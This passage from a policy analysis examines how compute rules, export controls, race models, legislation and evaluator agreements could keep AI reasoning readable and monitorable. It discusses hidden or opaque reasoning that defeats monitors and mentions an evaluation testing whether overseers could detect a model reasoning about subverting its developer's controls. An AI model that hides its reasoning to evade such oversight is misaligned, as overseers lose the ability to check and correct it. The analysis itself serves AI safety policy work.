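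A compute cap doesn't necessarily push research toward hidden reasoning, but it does nothing to prevent that shift. A government could also limit opaque serial depth. Developers would then face the longer delay of 23 to 66 days, on top of the much larger slowdown from the cap.

Aguirre considers it an advantage that his cap is "relatively agnostic" about how developers build their software, but he acknowledges that it may have to fall as algorithms improve. If software efficiency triples every year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year to hold capability constant, and it would reach his reporting threshold of 10²⁵ after 4.2 years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it would take two years.

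Software may also improve faster as AI does more of the research. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Reason. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

### DeepSeek and the chip controls

US export controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether scarce compute changes how developers build models. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. The chip calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. In October 2023 the United States banned sales of the H800 to China.

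The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report gives a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek combined several ways of saving compute, memory and communication. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The model also compresses the data it stores about earlier tokens. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. It scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving the data.

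DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, his engineers explained that they avoided splitting individual layers across several chips during training, and divided the model in other ways, because the links between H800 chips were slow. This is good evidence that a chip rule can change engineering decisions.

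The evidence that export controls prompted the other methods is weaker. Google researchers had published on mixtures of experts years before the controls, and compressed memory makes a model cheaper to run on any chip. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, but it did this to reduce traffic on the network between machines, which Nvidia had not slowed down for the H800.

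Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly what the existing trend of falling costs would predict. He had an interest in that conclusion, as the head of a rival company and a supporter of export controls. A comparison with Meta is evidence against it. Training V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on six operations per active weight for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than 11 times as much, for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months earlier and scored lower on most of DeepSeek's tests. Meta had plenty of chips and chose a simpler design that uses every weight for every token, because it wanted stable training. This is what one would expect if scarcity encourages efficiency, although two companies can differ for many other reasons.

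Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips, or how scarce its chips were. Outside estimates of its stock vary widely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes gaps in the controls. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips through overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule to address this until November 2026. By May the department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

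Despite a shortage of chips, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 that writes its chain of thought in text users can read. An early version mixed languages in its reasoning during training, so DeepSeek voluntarily rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but, DeepSeek reported, slightly lowered performance. But written reasoning was the best method available at the time, so R1 isn't evidence of what DeepSeek would do if hidden reasoning worked better.

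V3 does show how efficiency weakens a threshold. It used only a third of the compute at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A government that can influence the price of compute might assume that a higher price is always safer, because it slows the race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that this depends on the safety tax. In the simplest version of their model, two developers compete for one prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

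p = B × X_pᵝ

s = A × X_sᵅ × p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance (p) and safety (s), A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to more compute. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A disaster destroys the prize and harms both developers.

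If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

More compute therefore makes the system safer only if α is greater than θβ. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, a higher price increases safety if θ > α/β and reduces it if θ is lower. (Their introduction states the condition the other way round, but the derivation supports this version.)

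If α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is at θ = 1. If each of the two developers starts with nine-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster, the chance that neither causes one is 81 percent. A price rise then leads them to halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, their odds improve to 12.7 to one and the chance of no disaster rises to 86 percent. If θ is 0.5, their odds fall to 7.6 to one and the chance falls to 78 percent, because they lose more from cutting safety research than they gain from building weaker systems. In the full model, they would also change how they divide their compute.

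In the model, the government can also charge each developer a different price. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that developers care only about winning. A developer that wanted more capable AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance.

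Smaller subsidies can do harm. When the safety tax is high, giving no subsidy is better than halving the price for either developer or both, and halving it for only the more productive developer is the least harmful of those subsidies. Helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rival is usually good if only the winner can cause a disaster, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely. This makes it hard for a government to choose which company to subsidize, since they all claim to care about safety.

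Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically rather than proving them. They had a computer find each developer's best response to the other at many combinations of parameter values, and accepted a claim if it held at every combination they tested. There is also little evidence on how safety scales with compute, so nobody can say which side of the threshold frontier AI is on.

The model's main gap on architecture is that compute is its only input. Developers in the model respond to a high compute price by doing less of everything, but real developers can loop their layers instead. If looping made their systems harder to make safe, θ would rise and cancel some or all of the benefit of the higher price.

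### Compute in exchange for a verified design

A compute rule could affect design directly if developers got more or cheaper compute for using a verified architecture. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research a version in which a developer would commit to a level of safety in return for a discount. Keep the Future Human describes hardware that could help enforce such a deal. With "attested training", chips would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to train a model. Chips could also run on a metered licence and stop working if it was not renewed.

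One possible procedure combines these ideas. A developer would submit its architecture before training, and an inspector would calculate the opaque serial depth. If the depth was low enough, the developer would get a licence for the compute at a reduced price. The chips would then prove that the developer had run the approved code.

Based on the SMELT figures, a discount of 7 to 18 percent on the price of training compute could make up for the extra operations in a model without loops. For a $1 billion training run, that is $70 million to $180 million. If chips were rationed, the developer would need 7 to 22 percent more of them to finish on time. Weight-sparse models would need a discount of 99 to 99.9 percent, even if someone solved their scaling problem.

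A discount also lowers the average price of compute, which reduces safety in Jensen's model when the safety tax is high. In that case, a surcharge of 7 to 22 percent on looped models would be better than a discount for the others, because it would remove the looped design's training cost advantage without making compute cheaper for anyone.

Attestation would work well for checking architecture because the number of loops is visible in the code. It would not show whether a model's written reasoning was honest or complete. The proof also covers only the chips that produce it, so a developer might train an ordinary model under licence and add loops later in a shorter run on other hardware. To prevent this, the government would have to check the models companies run as well as the ones they train. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of his plan,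 but that plan limits compute, not model design.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most drastic compute rule before Congress is in the bill Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House version defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used more compute than that for GPT-4 in 2023, so the definition would cover far more than the latest flagship models, though not DeepSeek-V3.

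The bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying one not already on the market, until the new department had its staff and safety rules. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet, modified or disabled.

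The pause could work against safer architectures. OpenAI couldn't train a non-looping replacement for Astra, while Astra itself might stay in use. Developers could still do research below 10²⁵ operations, where the obvious goal would be to get more capability out of the permitted compute. The licensing stage would be more useful for steering. Companies would need permission before they developed a model, so the department could object to an architecture before anyone had spent much on it, though it would have to write its own rule about design.

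The bill would also ban systems based on their capabilities, outlawing superintelligence and any system that shows one of six "precursor" characteristics. In Reason, Del Schlangen points out that the first of these is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models can do. On that reading, the bill would make current frontier models illegal, whatever their architecture. Schlangen also objects that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" (AI building better AI) and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Some offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

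Sanders and Casar have already changed their definition of superintelligence once. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their press release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred only to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions cover systems that could destroy or disempower humanity.

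In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a response to the early announcement, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country acting alone. But he saw arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting several years, and supported a federal AI agency. A temporary pause would at least let the government revise its rules as researchers learned which designs they could inspect.

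In September, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won the November elections. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants the pause and the ban on the agenda from the first day. The current bills expire with the old Congress in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

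The new Democratic majorities are still too small to pass the bill without Republicans. Most legislation needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and President Trump would probably veto the bill. In a September speech quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he promised to "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so even united Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

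A narrower law has a better chance of passing. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Auditors would probably see new architectures long before the public did, and Congress could also ask them to report opaque serial depth.

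## Rival companies and rival countries

A US law on AI architecture would apply only to companies under US jurisdiction, which might have to compete with others that use whatever design works best. Whether a safer design would survive depends on how many sales a company would lose because of a small disadvantage and whether its rivals had to follow the same rule.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 billion a year. Each can use a design whose reasoning people can read, or a slightly more capable one that hides its reasoning. If only one developer uses the hidden design, it takes $4 billion of the other's sales. But hidden reasoning leads to accidents that scare customers away from both companies, so each developer that uses it costs both itself and its rival an expected $2 billion a year. The table shows what one developer earns, in billions of dollars.

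| | Rival's design is readable | Rival's design is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Own design is readable | 50 | 44 |
| Own design is hidden | 52 | 46 |

Each developer earns $2 billion more with the hidden design, whatever its rival does. So both choose it and earn $46 billion each, though they would have earned $50 billion each with readable designs. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A $3 billion penalty for hidden designs reduces the bottom row to 49 and 43, so the readable design is the better choice in both columns. Both developers therefore choose it, neither pays the penalty, and each earns $4 billion more than it would without the rule. If the rule binds only one developer, that developer earns $44 billion and its rival earns $52 billion. Accident losses halve, but the developer that obeys the rule earns less than it would with no rule.

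The dilemma also disappears if the safer design loses a developer few enough sales. If the loss were only $1 billion, a developer that hid the reasoning would lose more from accidents than it gained. Giving up looped layers would delay a developer by an estimated nine to 27 days, and the effect of that delay depends on how fast customers switch to rivals.

In a race for a single prize, even a tiny disadvantage can be decisive. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly. A rival that is 2 percent faster would finish a 100-week project about two weeks sooner and take the whole prize. In today's AI market, a small disadvantage matters less because customers also pay for the second-best model. It would matter much more if companies came to believe that the first to reach some level of AI would win permanently.

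Some dangers affect everyone, regardless of who causes them. Suppose one design that hides a model's reasoning is enough to create a risk of catastrophe with an expected cost of $10 billion to each developer, and a second such design adds no further risk. Ignoring the smaller accidents, a developer whose rival is careful earns $50 billion by being careful too and $44 billion by hiding its model's reasoning. If the rival has already chosen the hidden design, the developer earns $36 billion by being careful and $40 billion by copying the rival. A catastrophe twice as bad would lower the last two figures equally, so copying would still earn $4 billion more.

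*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion about AGI, arguing that developers race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing goes against a developer's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. In the $10 billion example, racing is a mistake if the rival would otherwise hold back, but not if the rival will race anyway. Developers in that position need convincing evidence of what their rivals are doing more than they need a penalty.

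### A race with one winner

The best-known model of a race between AI developers is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety. The developer with the highest score wins, and everyone gets a payoff of zero if the winner causes a disaster.

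The outcome depends on how much the developers mind losing. Let winning safely be worth 1 and losing to a safe winner be worth 1 − e. With e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose the stronger developer is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s. Its rival can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the rival, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

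s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.4. If e is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

A rule that made both developers completely safe would lower both their scores and leave the same one in front. If the rule bound only the leader, then with e = 1 the rival would win by choosing safety just below 0.8. The leader would lose the race, but the chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to about 20, because the rival would no longer have to take such large risks to win. A government that cares mostly about avoiding disaster might accept that trade, but one that fears its rival's victory as much as a disaster would not.

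This calculation assumes that the developers know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Inspectors might therefore do more good if they told rivals that a company uses a readable design without also revealing how capable its next model is.

### Developers and the companies that adapt their models

A hospital or bank usually buys AI from a company that has adapted a frontier developer's model. A government could regulate the developer, the adapter or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating only the adapter can make the product less safe.

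In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and the adapter then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. They normally bargain over their shares, but with an equal split and convenient numbers for prices and costs, their profits are

developer: β₁ − β₀²

adapter: β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

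| Minimum safety required by law | Developer's safety (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the adapter | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 for the adapter | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the adapter | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the developer and the adapter each add 0.5 to the product's safety. If the law requires the adapter to reach 0.9, the developer stops spending on safety because the adapter must meet the requirement even without help, and the final product is less safe than before. A stricter requirement of 1.2 raises safety but leaves the adapter with no profit. When the law binds both companies, the product is safer and each company earns more than without regulation, because neither can leave the safety work to the other.

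The paper's example has one developer and three adapters, and includes both safety and performance. A safety minimum of 1.2 for the adapters alone lowered safety in two of the three markets and in total. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer increased safety without changing performance. Laufer and colleagues say well-placed rules can improve performance too.

These gains depend on customers paying for safety. Customers rarely know a model's architecture, so a developer might earn nothing extra from a readable one, and a rule would then only cost the developer money. The paper also leaves out competing developers. Its warning is still relevant because an adapter can add a monitor to a model but can't remove the loops from its layers. A rule aimed only at adapters would give the developer no reason to change the design.

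### The national lead

Countries face a similar choice, but no world government can fine them. The argument against a national design rule is that it would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on. The country that gets ahead would gain military and economic power, and its designs would spread around the world. The rule could therefore weaken the United States without making AI safer. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

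The law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that it wrongly assumes that leads last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that moving faster improves national security. His main evidence against lasting leads is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If AI spreads that quickly, he argues, a country that gives up safeguards gains a few months and then faces rivals with the same dangerous technology.

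That figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index 2025, which predates the dispute over Astra, so it is weak evidence about today's gap. It also measures test scores, which don't translate directly into months. Abiri's claim that good rules often speed up innovation needs more support, because studies of environmental regulation find that such regulation redirects research much more reliably than it pays for itself.

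Short leads also support the opposing argument, because a country that is only three months ahead would lose its whole lead in a three-month delay. The table compares the delays estimated earlier with leads of different lengths.

| Safer design | Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No looped layers | 9 to 27 days | 10–30% | 5–15% | 2–7% |
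| Any design that needs twice the compute | 3 months | All | Half | A quarter |
| Weight-sparse model | 20 to 31 months | More than all | More than all | More than all |

A rule against looping would leave the leader in front in every column, but a rule requiring weight-sparse models would put it far behind, even if someone solved the problem of scaling them. The national-lead argument is therefore strong only against rules that would set the leader back a long way.

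A small delay may grow. If a safer design started three months behind and fell another 3.6 months behind each year, as in the earlier example of a growing tax, it would use up a six-month lead in about ten months. A government that wanted to protect its lead could give the rule an expiry date, or suspend it if the measured loss grew.

The same comparison applies to closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A rule on commercial developers can keep a dangerous design out of general use only until an open-weight developer copies it. Judging by the depths Sheffield and colleagues found, open-weight developers aren't rushing toward hidden reasoning yet. But someone who downloads a model can retrain it however they like, and no seller controls it after that.

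Fast copying could even help a safer design spread. DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning, though no American law required it to. If leading American developers kept improving models with readable reasoning, followers might copy those too, but they would stop as soon as hidden reasoning gave them a clear advantage.

### Checking a foreign design

Before agreeing to keep AI reasoning readable, two countries would each want a way to check that the other was complying. This is fairly easy for an open-weight model because anyone can calculate its opaque serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chinese officials can't do the same for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI keeps its architecture secret. An agreement on design might therefore require American companies to reveal more than some Chinese companies already publish.

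AI companies are reluctant to share their architectures even with American evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic still withholds model architecture by default, because the evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. It can share the architecture after internal approval if the question is important enough. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may also remove certain architectural details from METR's published reports.

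Anthropic has already used its right to remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A company that won't let a friendly evaluator publish such evidence is unlikely to show it to a foreign government.

Inspectors wouldn't necessarily have to learn the design, though. The two governments could agree on a program that calculates a model's depth and checks it against the limit, and run it on a computer they had both examined. The developer would load its code, and the computer would output only a pass or fail result and a fingerprint of the code, a short string that would change if the code did. Attestation by the chips could then show that the developer had trained and deployed that version.

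The hardest part would be finding the chips that weren't included. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, and that Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own. Proof from American chips would not cover a model trained on Chinese ones. Each country would need access to the other's data centres or confidence that it could detect hidden ones. Export controls also give China little reason to rely on American hardware for the proof.

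### Rules for foreign sellers

A country or bloc with a large market can set rules without an international treaty by applying them to everyone who sells there. The EU's AI Act already does this for documentation. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on non-members by restricting trade in CFCs with them.

The earlier developer has $50 billion in revenue, half of it profit, and a safer design would cost it $2.5 billion a year. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, leaving would cost it $5 billion in profit, so it would rather comply. If only a twentieth were there, leaving would cost $1.25 billion, so it would rather leave. But if the design cost only 0.2 percent of revenue, a market with just 0.4 percent of its sales would bring in $100 million in profit, enough to cover the whole cost. Smaller markets can therefore spread a safer design only if it is cheap.

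Companies' threats to leave over regulation are not always serious. Abiri cites a 2023 news report that OpenAI might leave the EU if EU regulations were too demanding. The company stayed and later signed the EU's code of practice.

Market-access rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, or a Chinese developer that sells only in China. Sellers may also offer a readable version in one market and a hidden one elsewhere, as they could with government customers.

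### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge.

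None of the four commitments mentions architecture. A company could build a model that loops its layers many times and still comply, provided its monitoring worked. In principle this resembles a performance standard, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company can therefore decide for itself what counts as working monitoring. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Those meetings would be a good place to agree on how to measure monitorability.

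The pledges to embed evaluators came earlier that month. Amodei made Anthropic's on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as part of both the company's pledge and the accord.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, making agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering them source code, model checkpoints and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of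 the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Source code would show whether a model loops its layers, so OpenAI's terms may be better than Anthropic's for checking a design. But no assessor has the job of judging designs. Apollo Research comes closest. One of the four questions in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether overseers could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developer's controls. If Apollo found that they couldn't, it could say so publicly, subject to the removal of confidential details, which would give customers and legislators independent evidence about hidden reasoning at a leading developer. The work lasts four months, so the full results are unlikely before March 2027.

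In the two-developer game, promises to keep reasoning readable would be more credible if evaluators could tell each company whether its rival had broken them. Evaluators can't do this while one company withholds its architecture by default and the other sets the scope of each assessment. METR works at both companies, but Clubic reports that METR's Anthropic team keeps its work separate even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A rival could still learn something useful if METR published a yes or no answer to an agreed question about design.

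### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. The countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

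The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That restricts how armed forces use a model, whatever its architecture. Nothing in these public accounts refers to readable reasoning or any other design property.

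Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. But Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in his speech at the Shenzhen summit he rejected any "globalist" regulation and anything else that might restrain the technology. A treaty limiting opaque serial depth would be such a restraint.

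An exchange of testing methods is more realistic. The two countries could compare tests of how much a monitor can detect from a model's reasoning without revealing any architecture or accepting a limit. That wouldn't stop either from adopting hidden reasoning, but it would give them a common measure if they later wanted an agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.
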